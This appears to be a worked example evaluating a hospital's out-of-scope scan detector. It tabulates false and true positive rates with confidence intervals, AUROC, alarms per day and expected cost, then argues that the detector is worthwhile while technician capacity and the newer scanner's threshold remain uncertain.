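The hospital assumes that one scan in 100 is out of scope, and that three quarters of those are abdominal scans and the rest show pulmonary embolisms. Losses are in units of one false alarm.

| Quantity | Result | 95% interval | Basis |
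|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0.62 | – | 200 calibration scans, fixed before the test |
| FPR | 4.5% | 2.1–8.4% | 200 patients |
| FPR, older scanner | 2.7% | 0.7–6.7% | 150 patients |
| FPR, newer scanner | 10.0% | 3.3–21.8% | 50 patients |
| TPR, abdominal scans | 97% | 91.5–99.4% | 100 patients, kind used in fitting |
| TPR, pulmonary embolism | 71% | 61.1–79.6% | 100 patients, kind not used in fitting |
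| AUROC, abdominal scans | 0.99 | 0.98–1.00 | same patients |
| AUROC, pulmonary embolism | 0.94 | 0.91–0.97 | same patients |
| Scans without a score | 4 of 800 | – | all abdominal, counted as flagged |
| Alarms per day | 5.4 | – | calculated from FPR and TPR |
| Precision | 17% | – | calculated from FPR and TPR |
| Expected cost per day | 9.2 | – | 50 without a detector |

Even with the FPR at the top of its interval and both TPRs at the bottom of theirs, the cost would be about 16 a day, far below 50, so the hospital has good reason to use the detector. It can't yet be sure that the technician will keep up, because the technician has time for only six scans a day and an FPR of 8.4% would mean about eight false alarms. Even if the FPR were still 4.5% with 2,000 test patients, the upper limit would be about 5.5%, which together with the correct alarms would mean slightly more than six scans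 a day. The newer scanner may need its own threshold, but only five of its patients had false alarms, so the hospital should first collect more normal scans from it.
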